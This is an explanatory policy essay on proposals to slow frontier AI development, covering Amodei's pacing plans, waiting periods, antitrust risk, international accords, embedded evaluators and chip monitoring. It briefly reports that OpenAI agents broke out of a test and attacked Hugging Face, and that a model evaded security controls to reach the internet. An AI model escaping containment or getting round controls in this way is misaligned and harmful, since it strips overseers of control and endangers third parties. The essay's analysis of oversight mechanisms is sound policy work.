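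Amodei still thinks that pause would have been a mistake, since safety researchers could learn so little from the models of the time. He asked its supporters what they would do with the extra time. One answer is that they could have worked out how to measure and check a slowdown, which doesn't require powerful models to study. Three years later, employees of AI companies were complaining that nobody had done this.

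Amodei said in September 2026 that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test over the summer and attacked Hugging Face. Under his version of pacing, outsiders would confirm that companies had used the extra time to make their models safer.

### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short public statement. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing this research.

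The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not yet for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggests that they may have been allowing for the political climate. The vagueness probably also helped to attract signatures, since it let people sign whether they wanted to slow down now or only wanted the option.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic and about one in six at Google, and almost a quarter kept their names private. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

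John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. This is a good reason if AI is a Stag Hunt, because each company then needs to know that the others are willing to slow down, and that the others know it is willing too. But most of the signatories don't decide how fast their companies develop AI.

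After the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training, Altman, too, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's two plans

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps, which he said did not have to happen strictly in order:

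1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
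3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal within hours, according to investor Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Their endorsements did not commit anyone to slowing down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the proposal.

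On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law. As Parekh summarises it, the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier and would have five main parts:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the dangers each time it started to train a frontier model or use one internally, not just before selling it. It would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test models and could block both their release and their training.
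- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to let them in.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing.** Once models reached certain levels of ability, the company could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they follow the new rules.

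For the last part of the plan, he considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He prefers to block training until safeguards are ready because this rewards companies for making AI safer (Derek Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A cap slows careful and careless companies equally, whereas a careful company could get a block lifted sooner. But someone has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and every blocked company would have a strong reason to argue that its own were.

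Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei's speed limit restricts how quickly a company can reach a given level of ability, but not how high that level can be.

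### What a waiting period does

Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days between training a much more powerful model and using it to improve the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

A waiting period before researchers can use a new model usually delays the next one by less than the length of the wait, because they keep working with the old AI in the meantime. Suppose developing the next model takes 90 days with the old AI, and the new model makes researchers faster once they can use it. The table shows how many days they then need.

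| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 75 | 77 | 85 | 90 |
| Twice as fast | 45 | 52 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 times as fast | 9 | 22 | 63 | 90 |

Anthropic's 14-day experiment delays the next model by about two days if the new model makes research 20 per cent faster. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait more than doubles the time to the next model. With a 90-day wait, development takes at least 90 days however good the new model is. The rule therefore slows research only a little while AI gives researchers modest help. It slows research most if recursive self-improvement takes off, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

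The rule has some gaps. Anthropic still lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and some of that work, such as a better tool for finding errors in training code, would also help build more capable models. A company could also develop a series of models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. If a company took longer than 90 days to train a model, it could wait out the period and still use the new model for much of the work on its successor.

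### Who should set the pace

Sacks responded to the September plan by saying that companies worried about their models could slow down without waiting for the government. They can, and Anthropic did in November. Deciding alone also avoids the legal risk of an agreement. But a company can't keep slowing down alone for long because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week halt that OpenAI didn't match would use up about half of that lead.

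Karpf objects to leaving the decision with the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the danger worse, and describes the present situation as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he thinks technology develops in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation works by changing what is profitable. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection. In September only Anthropic had committed to accepting inspectors, but the outline would legally require every frontier company to accept them and would let regulators stop a training run.

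Other critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports keeping state laws and liability, but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate". He argues that Amodei must believe competent work and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy would make no sense. If that belief is wrong, companies would need to do more than follow the same plan a little more slowly. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes further than a waiting period.

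### The antitrust problem

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause in training looks much like an agreement to cut output, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

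Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly do good. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the problem as most acute for a coordinated pause. It cites Anthropic's public statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A rival could accept this offer without a meeting or a contract, and a court would then have to decide whether the two had made an agreement.

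On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Public statements seem weak evidence of a conspiracy, particularly when the companies kept releasing models. But even a weak suit gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise its executives not to discuss speed with competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

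The government could reduce the antitrust risk without a new law. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Companies would then have less to fear from regulators, but private customers could still sue. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would solve more of the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, and it would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

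### What governments and companies agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. During Xi's state visit to the United States later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

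Bessent said on 10 November that the channel was for rapid warnings. The talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It is unclear whether the talks took place in November.

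A warning about an escaped AI could be very valuable to the country that receives it. It could also keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. But a country can send such warnings without slowing its AI development.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes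 any problems.

These are useful precautions against accidents, but the auditors report to the company's own board, so OpenAI would not learn from them whether Google was being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies stop racing only if they can see that their rivals have stopped, and the accord doesn't let them see this. Huang signed the accord although he had opposed Amodei's plan, which suggests he didn't expect it to slow anyone down.

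Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

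In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

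Britain plans a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. In the statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, is worried about AI improving itself without human direction, but these aims do not include a limit on how fast AI is developed.

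Members of Congress have proposed the most far-reaching measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government place its own evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI's abilities grow.

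| | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Only as a political promise | Nobody; each country reports its own incidents | No |
| White House accord | No | Internal teams and outside auditors, who report to the company's board | No |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No |
| Bills in Congress | Yes, if they pass | A new federal regulator | All could block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act could limit the pace |
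| Manchester Compact | Not yet written | Independent checkers, not yet named | Not in the announced aims |

Everything governments or companies had signed by early December concerned information and precautions. The only text that would let a government set the pace of AI development was the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Even if it passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At its 2026 rate, Anthropic could release about seven more versions of Claude Fable in that time.

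### Inspectors inside the companies

An embedded evaluator could quite easily check some limits that an outside tester, who sees only the finished model, could not check at all. To verify a waiting period, an evaluator with an employee's account would find out when the company finished training a model, then check the records of who used it afterwards and for what. To verify a delay in training, the evaluator would look at what the company's largest groups of chips were doing.

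Anthropic has given access to evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It has also moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters, to make them harder to steal. This is sensible, but it is more important to include evaluators when fewer people can enter a cluster.

A rival also has to believe what the evaluators report. In November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on internal data and interviews with staff. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). That reason is plausible, but OpenAI has to trust METR's conclusion without seeing that evidence.

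The biggest gap in inspections is that an evaluator at Anthropic learns nothing about Moonshot, a Chinese company. Beijing is unlikely to let Americans work inside a Chinese laboratory, and it is also hard to imagine Chinese evaluators working inside an American one.

### Watching the chips

Chips are harder to hide than research, because a large training run uses thousands of them for weeks in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. Governments could keep a register of advanced chips, inspect the data centres that hold them and compare each site's power use with what its owner declares. Chipmakers could also build in hardware that records how much computation a chip does, or that prevents chips from being linked into very large groups without permission. Few companies make advanced chips, so a handful of governments could require such hardware in nearly all new ones.

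Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complains that society currently has no way to stop the development of superintelligence, even if it wanted to. He quotes a proposal that governments develop "hardware-enabled mechanisms" before they need them, and lists slowing or stopping the production of frontier chips among other options.

Monitoring new chips would not cover existing ones. Chips smuggled into China, for example, would presumably be missing from even an honestly kept register. Someone with the equivalent of 6,600 H100s in one building, about 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of the smuggled total, could repeat the final training of DeepSeek's V3 in less than three weeks. Matching a current frontier model would take far more computing power, so a register would be better at catching the largest projects than smaller ones that are still dangerous.

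It is also hard to tell from outside what a chip is working on. Pre-training is recognisable because thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks. But an AI agent writing code for its successor looks much like one writing code for a bank. The use of AI to develop new AI, which Amodei most wants to slow, is therefore among the hardest activities to detect by monitoring hardware.

Chinese officials who see American chip policy as an attempt to contain their country would have little reason to accept American chips that send back information about their owners, and Chinese companies can already train some models on Chinese chips. An agreement would probably require chipmakers in both countries to install monitors that the other side could examine, which neither government has offered.

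### Did anyone slow down?

Google shows the least sign of slowing down. In September, Hassabis supported a coordinated slowdown, and Google then released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, by Artificial Analysis' count. At the end of November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Google didn't break a promise, since Hassabis had backed slowing down together and the other companies hadn't slowed.

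OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls and accessed the internet without permission. As with the pause after the attack on Hugging Face, it was reacting to its own failure. It had still released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

Releases are a poor test of whether a company has slowed down, however. Frontier models take months to build, so companies had probably done much of the work on their October models before Amodei published his September essay. A slowdown that began in September might not show up in releases until 2027. The dates when companies start training are better evidence, but outsiders know only what the companies tell them.

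By that measure Anthropic has the strongest claim. It postponed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and Amodei says it will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. He says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of its capabilities work. Reassigning staff is a sacrifice and is hard to reverse quickly, so it is better evidence of intent than an essay.

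Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the filters that detect misuse, though it had already started selling Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in November. That pause protects the public from misuse but doesn't by itself slow research, because Anthropic's own staff can still use the models. Separately, it limited even internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

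METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic kept up that pace but made no progress for six weeks of the year, it would still advance about 77 per cent faster than before. The delay's actual effect is smaller, because the company can keep improving its existing models while it waits.

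METR's finding shows that Anthropic was moving much faster in the autumn, when Amodei was calling for a slowdown, than it had been the year before. METR did its work before Anthropic announced the delay, so the finding can't show whether the new measures will have an effect.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei announced it, less than two weeks after the company had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. One day's trading could reflect many things, and a company with that much new money can afford to wait more easily than most. Still, executives at other companies now have one example of a company announcing a delay without its share price falling that day.
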